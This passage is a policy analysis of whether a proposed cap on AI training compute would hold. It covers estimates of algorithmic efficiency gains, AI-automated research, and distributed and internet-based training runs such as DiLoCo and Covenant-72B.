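In MIRI's post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, he drew a line through the successive records for the least compute used to reach it, from 2023 to 2025. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average weighted by his own judgement of each line. He forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

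Some of these lines pass through only a handful of models. The required compute fell about twofold a year at one score and almost 30,000-fold at another. A commenter on the full post called the method unreliable, adding that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks and that the comparison leaves out the extra inference compute reasoning models use. But the commenter's own forecast was not far from Scher's. DeepSeek had reached one score in September 2025 with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the commenter expected somebody to reach it a year later with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold fall.

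Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review of these estimates, gives a best guess that algorithmic efficiency improves 10-fold a year, including gains from post-training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

### Why the figures are so far apart

The threefold estimate by Ho and colleagues covers pretraining up to 2023 and excludes distilled models. Scher's estimate covers later years, includes post-training, and may include models distilled from stronger ones. It is also easier to match an existing capability than to reach it first.

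*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that training compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold over its sample period, while algorithmic improvements that all developers shared raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Yet it also finds that the compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Efficiency gains seem to do much more to spread existing capabilities than to produce new ones. The high estimates are therefore more relevant to a developer who wants to match Grok 4 under a cap than to one who wants to surpass every existing model.

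The lowest recent estimate of efficiency improvement, 1.57-fold a year, comes from a controlled experiment. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose a published training recipe and a public dataset typical of each period from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models with different combinations of recipe and dataset. Over the whole period, better data contributed a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP and their tests were fairly easy, so the experiment could have missed improvements that matter only in large models. It also left out synthetic data, which frontier developers use heavily.

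Some estimates of algorithmic progress agree only by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that all come to roughly a threefold or fourfold gain per year, but one of them is based on the price of using a model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the gain on that measure at 3.22-fold per year after allowing for cheaper hardware. A lower price for using a model does not show that training it took less compute.

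### How long a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would hold

The table uses the earlier formula to show how much the delay depends on these estimates. It assumes a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and a capability that now takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the cap. As before, r is the yearly fall in the compute required.

| Estimate | Yearly fall (r) | Time until the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| Small controlled runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times | 13.8 years |
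| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 5.7 years |
| Llama-based estimate, 2025 | 6 times | 3.5 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess, 2026 | 10 times | 2.7 years |
| Catching up, median line | 16 times | 2.2 years |
| Catching up, weighted average | 60 times | 1.5 years |

At the threefold rate, reaching the same capability would take about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP after one year and 1.9 × 10²⁵ after three. The required compute would fall below the cap during the sixth year.

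All of these figures hold only if past rates continue under a cap. Developers achieved those rates while their largest runs were growing severalfold a year, so the rates might fall if runs stopped growing.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

The threefold estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed modern improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. They found a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, even after adding other papers' estimates for improvements they could not test.

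Most of the missing gain seemed to come from two changes that help more as runs get larger. One was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The other change was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, known as Chinchilla scaling after a DeepMind model. Extending these trends to the compute typical of 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360-fold, and the two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

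If this is right, growing compute can look like better algorithms. A developer who kept training larger transformers without improving the design would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency over the LSTM. A cap on training compute would immediately end that part of the gain.

The result is tentative because the models had at most 29 million weights. Epoch AI points out that the conclusions extrapolate from experiments that stop at about 10¹⁸ FLOP to 10²³ FLOP. It also notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

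Efficiency gains that depend on scale can also help a developer catch up. Gundlach and colleagues define a gain as the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match an old run of a given size, so a gain that grows with size is greatest for the largest old runs. Their total implies that a modern transformer trained with about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP would match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²². A new design that scales well could therefore let a run under the cap match even a very large old run, but someone would have to discover it first.

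*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out the extreme case. Let K be capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. The usual assumption is

K = A × T

so better algorithms always help. The extreme alternative is

K = min(A, T) × T

In this case, better algorithms improve capability only until A reaches T. If a cap held T fixed and A already exceeded T, capability would stop improving even if researchers found better algorithms.

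The paper also gives a reason why a long cap might not have this effect. Perhaps researchers found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If large runs became illegal, they would have good reason to look for methods that work well in small ones. Progress might then slow when the cap began and recover later.

The evidence also differs between skills. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the highest score that models could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. The ceiling fitted to earlier models still held closely for later ones on four of six benchmarks, but in maths the ceiling kept rising. A cap on pretraining might therefore hold some skills roughly in place while others kept improving, with post-training responsible for part of the difference.

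### Whether research needs large experiments

A cap would also slow efficiency gains if researchers needed large runs to discover them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines the experiments behind 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine needed almost no training compute because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently. About half of the 36 would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. About half would have been possible on eight H100s, and the MIRI draft allows 16 outside monitored facilities.

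All the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on a single machine with eight chips. The MIRI draft's reporting threshold for a single run is 250 times that amount. Barnett, himself a researcher at MIRI, concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His count leaves out failed experiments, unpublished work at closed companies, and later trials that checked whether an idea still worked in a large model. Those trials can matter a great deal. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Conversely, training a model to reason would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2 but became very valuable with stronger models.

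Gundlach and colleagues likewise expect limits on compute to make some improvements harder to discover. Of their two main examples, the transformer was clearly better even in tiny experiments, while the old and new rules for dividing compute gave similar results in small runs and diverged only in larger ones. But some larger runs would still be legal. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and is under the MIRI cap.

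However, Barnett found that among innovations that took significant compute to develop, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP in total to develop. The draft's cap might then start to slow research, though it applies to each run separately and researchers could still do many smaller runs.

### When AI systems do the research

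AI systems that can do AI research might find efficiency gains much faster than people do. Doubling the pace of discovery would square the yearly gain, r, so a threefold gain would become ninefold. The 500-fold gap would then close in 2.8 years instead of 5.7.

How far this could go depends on whether more research effort can make up for scarce compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this with two models and gets opposite answers. In the baseline model, researchers and compute can easily replace each other, so a large supply of AI researchers would speed up progress even with a fixed number of chips. The second model accounts for frontier experiments growing larger over time. In that model, adding researchers achieves little without more compute, so a cap on compute would hold back AI researchers as well as human ones. The data on research compute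 and wages are too limited to show which model is right.

Epoch AI describes a threshold for runaway progress, which is crossed if doubling total research effort more than doubles efficiency. Each improvement then helps AI researchers find the next one sooner. Estimates lie on both sides of that threshold. Many assume that efficiency improves threefold a year, and a tenfold rate would raise them. They also credit researchers with gains that may have come from larger runs, and correcting that would lower them. Epoch AI's review leans towards the view that compute strongly limits progress, but still gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of progress in a single year. That much progress would bring a capability that now takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP down to 5 × 10²¹, too small a run to require even a report under the MIRI draft.

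A shortage of good data could also slow AI researchers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) found no convincing case of a data shortage severe enough to stop progress from accelerating, though it expects some delay. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's related point that automated researchers could test many improvements in training data simply by trying them. If better data have driven most of the gains in pretraining, AI systems might be well suited to continuing those gains.

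A cap on training would not by itself stop algorithmic research, because people could keep using existing models. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. If such a model already exists when the cap begins, inspectors would have to check what people use it for.

### Lowering the cap and limiting research

The simplest remedy is to lower the cap as efficiency improves. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a cap that starts at L has to fall to L / rᵗ after t years to keep the same capability out of reach. But nobody knows r. After two years, a cap that started at 10²⁴ FLOP should stand at 1.1 × 10²³ if r is 3, and at 2.8 × 10²⁰ if r is 60, a 400-fold difference. Regulators would permit the capability they meant to forbid if they lowered the cap too slowly, and would ban a great deal of harmless work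 if they lowered it too fast.

Inspection also limits how far a cap can usefully fall. Sixteen H100s at their full rated speed perform about 4 × 10²² FLOP in a month. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a capability that now takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need only that much after about 8.6 years. If efficiency improves tenfold every year, it would take about 4.1 years. A developer could then train the model in a month on a cluster too small to count under the MIRI draft, whatever the official cap was. Supporters of a falling cap have accepted that the size of a run identifies a dangerous capability only for a time.

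Governments could also ration the total compute that each researcher or company uses. Barnett's example is 10²¹ FLOP a month. This would stop a developer from getting around a per-run limit by doing thousands of small experiments, but it would still leave enough compute to repeat all the original transformer experiments 25 times. The reason to ration total compute is that small runs could also lead to the forbidden capability, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the large run is the chokepoint.

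Limits on research itself go further. Barnett suggests interviewing the relevant researchers regularly about their work, but warns that they could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states might not let inspectors into classified programmes. Published methods cannot be withdrawn, and Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, whereas he thinks governments could recover from a failure in monitoring chips.

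People who propose a research ban concede the most about the limits of the chokepoint, because they accept that developers could also reach the same capability by inventing better algorithms. The large run would still be faster, and blocking it could give governments the years they need to organise limits on research.

### Efficiency and nuclear simulation

Better algorithms reduce the need for large training runs, much as the computer simulations that weapons laboratories adopted after they stopped testing reduce the need for nuclear tests. Those simulations mainly benefit states that have already tested, because laboratories check them against past explosions. By contrast, a developer can use a published training method without ever having done a large run.

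Not every method is public. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that technologies specific to one developer can change the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61. For a developer that far behind, obtaining the leader's methods would equal almost four years of progress at the threefold rate. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that secrecy could considerably slow smaller developers, but that they would still catch up eventually if some progress was shared.

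Nuclear newcomers have also benefited from shared knowledge, but mainly for simple weapons. Computers have become much faster in the thirty years since the comprehensive test ban opened for signature, yet no newcomer is publicly known to have built a thermonuclear weapon it could trust without testing. Even at the threefold annual rate, a newcomer to AI could close a 500-fold gap in compute in about six years.

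## Distributed training: one run across many sites

Distributed training divides a large run between computers in several places. Unlike better algorithms, it does not make the run smaller. The computers may be in a few data centres owned by one company, or they may be hundreds of machines owned by strangers.

### Why large runs stay in one place

A large run trains many copies of the model at once. Each group of chips holds one copy, works through its own share of a batch of text, and calculates a proposed change to every weight, called a gradient. The groups have to exchange and average their gradients before any of them can start the next batch, so that the copies stay identical.

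Each weight has its own gradient, so a bigger model has more data to exchange at every step. Links inside a modern data centre normally run at 400 gigabits per second or more, according to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Home connections are thousands of times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long ordinary computers would take to train DeepSeek-V3 in the usual way. The model has 671 billion weights in total, and its training took about 235,000 steps. At an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years, with the chips idle for nearly all of that time.

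Broken chips cause a milder version of the same problem, because every chip has to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each of which failed about once a year. The cluster spent only 58% of its time on useful work, even with software that could drop broken chips and carry on. Repairs are also easier when all the chips are in one building.

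### Training alone and averaging occasionally

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, is a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023. It lets each site work alone for long stretches:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved from the starting point and sends out the difference.
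4. The training program averages the differences and uses the average to update the starting weights.
5. Every site replaces its copy with the updated weights and goes back to step 2.

In its simplest form, the update is

w_new = w_old − α × (1/M) × Σ (w_old − w_m)

Here w_old is a weight's starting value, w_m is its value at site m after H steps, M is the number of sites, and α sets the size of the update. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.96. The differences are 0.10 and 0.04, and their average is 0.07. If α is 1, both sites continue from 0.93. DiLoCo also adds part of the earlier updates to each new one, which gives a much better model than plain averaging.

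A simple example shows the saving in data. A model with 10 billion weights, stored at four bytes each, trains for 10,000 steps. Every site must send 40 gigabytes at each exchange. The table assumes an upload speed of 100 megabits per second.

| How the sites exchange updates | Number of exchanges | Data sent by each site | Time spent sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 10,000 | 400 terabytes | About a year |
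| Every 100 steps | 100 | 4 terabytes | 3.7 days |
| Every 100 steps, rounded to one byte per weight | 100 | 1 terabyte | 22 hours |

Because the copies drift apart while the sites work alone, averaging them loses some of what each has learned. The original DiLoCo experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss, but the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, according to Epoch AI, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need about six times as many FLOP as a single site to produce an equally good model. Published experiments suggest that the loss is smaller for larger models, though nobody has tried anything close to 10,000 sites.

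Google's newer version doesn't have to wait for slow or broken machines. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, and the others catch up later. A simulated cluster of 1.2 million chips, divided into eight groups, spent 88% of its time on useful work. The method matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion weights, which is small by frontier standards.

### One company linking its own data centres

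*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own clusters from communities that train over the internet. The companies have a much easier task, because one that can afford a frontier run can also afford fast private fibre between its sites. It can then exchange updates at every step and avoid most of the loss that comes with DiLoCo.

Developers have already trained several frontier models this way. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across neighbouring data-centre buildings, but it has not published the model's size or training compute. Outsiders can therefore probably only guess how much compute the largest run of this kind used.

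Nvidia has published more about a test with Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion weights. It divided about 3,000 chips between two data centres some 1,000 kilometres apart, and they trained the model at more than 96% of their single-site speed. Fully training this model, on 9 trillion tokens, takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual formula, which is close to GPT-4's compute and less than 4% of Grok 4's. However, Nvidia was demonstrating speed, and the two sites may have done only part of the training.

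Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over much slower links, of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines how far a company could take distributed training by designing a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's. The run would use 23 data centres in the eastern United States, each near a power plant with spare capacity, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The sites would process a batch in about five seconds and then have a quarter of a second to exchange gradients for a model with 72 trillion weights. Each link would need 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

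This design is hypothetical. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can find enough electricity for them. Using more sites means more permits and more links that can fail, and a future training method might need faster communication than long-distance fibre allows.

The design also shows that distributing a run this way still requires large data centres. The average site would perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times as many as Grok 4's entire training. A government that could find and regulate one large data centre would have to do the same for 23, all belonging to a company it already knew.

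### Strangers training over the internet

Training over the internet is harder because the links are slow, the machines differ, and their owners may leave or cheat. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, is one of the best-known developers in this field, but only some of its models were trained this way.

INTELLECT-1 was a distributed pretraining run with up to 14 participants, each supplying eight H100s. More than 800 machines contributed to INTELLECT-2, but they helped with reinforcement learning on an existing base model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting, so the model's success is evidence about the company's methods, not about training over the internet.

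The largest well-documented training run over the internet up to December 2026 is Covenant-72B, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). The table compares it with INTELLECT-1 and with Pluralis-8B, a July 2026 run reported in *Agora* (2026). The FLOP figures come from the usual formula.

| Run | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Participants | Efficiency | Grok 4's compute is larger by |
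|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 at a time | Chips busy 82% of the time | 8,300 times |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 17 at a time, at least 70 in all | Chips busy 94.5% of the time | 1,000 times |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 | Loss close to that of a centralised run | 19,000 times |

Covenant-72B's participants trained alone for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, which the software had compressed more than 146-fold. Anyone could join the run. A program checked whether each participant's update improved the model, especially on the data assigned to that participant, to stop people from earning rewards by copying others. At one point too few people took part, so the team had to extend its training schedule.

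"Anyone" is a little misleading, because each participant needed at least eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip for data centres. Eight of them have about the computing power of 18 H100s. Under the MIRI draft, each participant would have had to keep its chips in a monitored facility. Pluralis-8B did use mostly consumer hardware, splitting the model between machines so that a computer with little memory could hold just a piece of it. But the run took 40 days and used about a nineteenth of Covenant-72B's compute.

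The efficiency figures in the table can also mislead, because a chip that is busy 94.5% of the time may still contribute less to training per operation than it would at a single site. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense, it scored 80.6% against 84.3%. These scores don't show that the efficiency loss was small, because Llama 2 dates from 2023. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a 2026 run at one site should have needed about a twentieth of Llama 2's compute to match it, and Covenant-72B used more than half. Slow links may not explain that whole difference, since the two models also used different data and methods.

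INTELLECT-1 is a somewhat fairer comparison. By Epoch AI's estimate, it was about as capable as a small Alibaba coding model that came out around the same time and used a similar amount of compute. Consilience 40B, also trained over the internet, did much worse. After 1.2 trillion tokens, its first checkpoint scored 24.2% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

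A blockchain company, 0G Labs (2026), disputes Covenant-72B's record. It announced that it had trained a 107-billion-weight model over ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connections in July 2025, and that it had begun retraining the model in public. A model with more weights does not necessarily take more compute to train. Two months after the announcement, Rahman still listed Covenant-72B as the largest published run to use a DiLoCo-type method.

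### Whether internet runs could reach the frontier

Researchers disagree about what keeps internet runs so small. Ege Erdil, who has modelled the limits of large training runs, thinks the internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier training, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. He considers a network of small data centres more plausible. Epoch AI is more optimistic about the engineering, because developers have yet to combine many known ways to reduce communication. It thinks the harder problem is getting enough people to contribute enough chips.

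The largest training runs over the internet grew about 20-fold a year between 2020 and 2025, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But internet runs started from almost nothing. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins on people's home computers. At its peak, it had enough computing power for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which would match GPT-4 but not Grok 4.

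Paying contributors might attract more hardware than relying on volunteers. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth around $30 billion, and the same investment in AI chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI still thinks internet projects are unlikely to gather enough compute for a frontier run this decade. Companies that can afford that much hardware have little reason to spread it out, since it runs more efficiently in a data centre.

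Reinforcement learning could make distribution easier, because a machine can generate attempts for a while without exchanging data with the others, even if its copy of the model is a few steps out of date. In INTELLECT-2, the machines that generated attempts used about four times as much compute as the ones that updated the weights. If developers keep shifting compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, they will be able to spread more of their training compute across sites.

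Under a low cap, training runs over the internet could matter even if they stayed below today's frontier. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute, but that was almost half the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Spreading a run and shrinking it

Distributed training doesn't reduce the number of operations a model requires. Suppose a capability takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at one site. Better algorithms would lower that figure, but spreading the run over eight sites with DiLoCo would raise it to about 7.5 × 10²⁶ if the efficiency loss measured in small experiments also applied at that scale. The developer would then need more chips or more time.

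Distributed training weakens the claim that a training run is one event at one site, but not the claim that a large run is necessary. Similarly, moving nuclear tests underground changed where the explosions took place, but designers still needed them.

A cap on total FLOP also applies to distributed runs. The MIRI draft treats chips that work together over a network as a single cluster, so scattering them does not make a forbidden run legal. Scher and colleagues based their plan for checking compliance on the fact that frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which remains true when the chips are far apart. Distributed training does weaken any rule that relies on those chips being in a few large buildings.

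A distributed run is still one run in the sense that its copies keep merging into a single model, with a definite start and a final set of weights. But it is harder to interrupt, because closing one building would not necessarily stop it. Participants in Covenant-72B joined and left throughout training, and Google designed its newer method so that training continues when a site fails. With DiLoCo, every site also holds a complete copy of the model from the beginning, so an inspector who shut down the run halfway would still have to find many copies of the latest weights. Splitting the model between machines, as in Pluralis-8B, avoids these complete copies.

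### The machines and people a secret run would need

MIRI's main reply is that a very large run becomes unwieldy when it is spread across many sites. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of separate groups of chips, and that technicians would have to visit each group to install and maintain it. The organisers could not be sure that every technician would keep the secret. They would also need a great many chips that governments had failed to track, and more of them than a run at one site would need, because distributed training is less efficient.

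This argument is strongest for a run at the frontier, but Rahman, whose full study MIRI's article summarises, extrapolates the estimates for large runs well beyond anything developers have tested. Rahman also finds that a run just above the proposed cap would need far fewer sites, which would leave fewer people who might talk. Enforcing the cap on these smaller runs would depend much more on how well governments tracked chips than on the difficulty of managing a huge operation. Such runs would also matter more as algorithms improved. Rahman thinks that chip tracking, whistleblower protection and inspections could together make it possible to police them.
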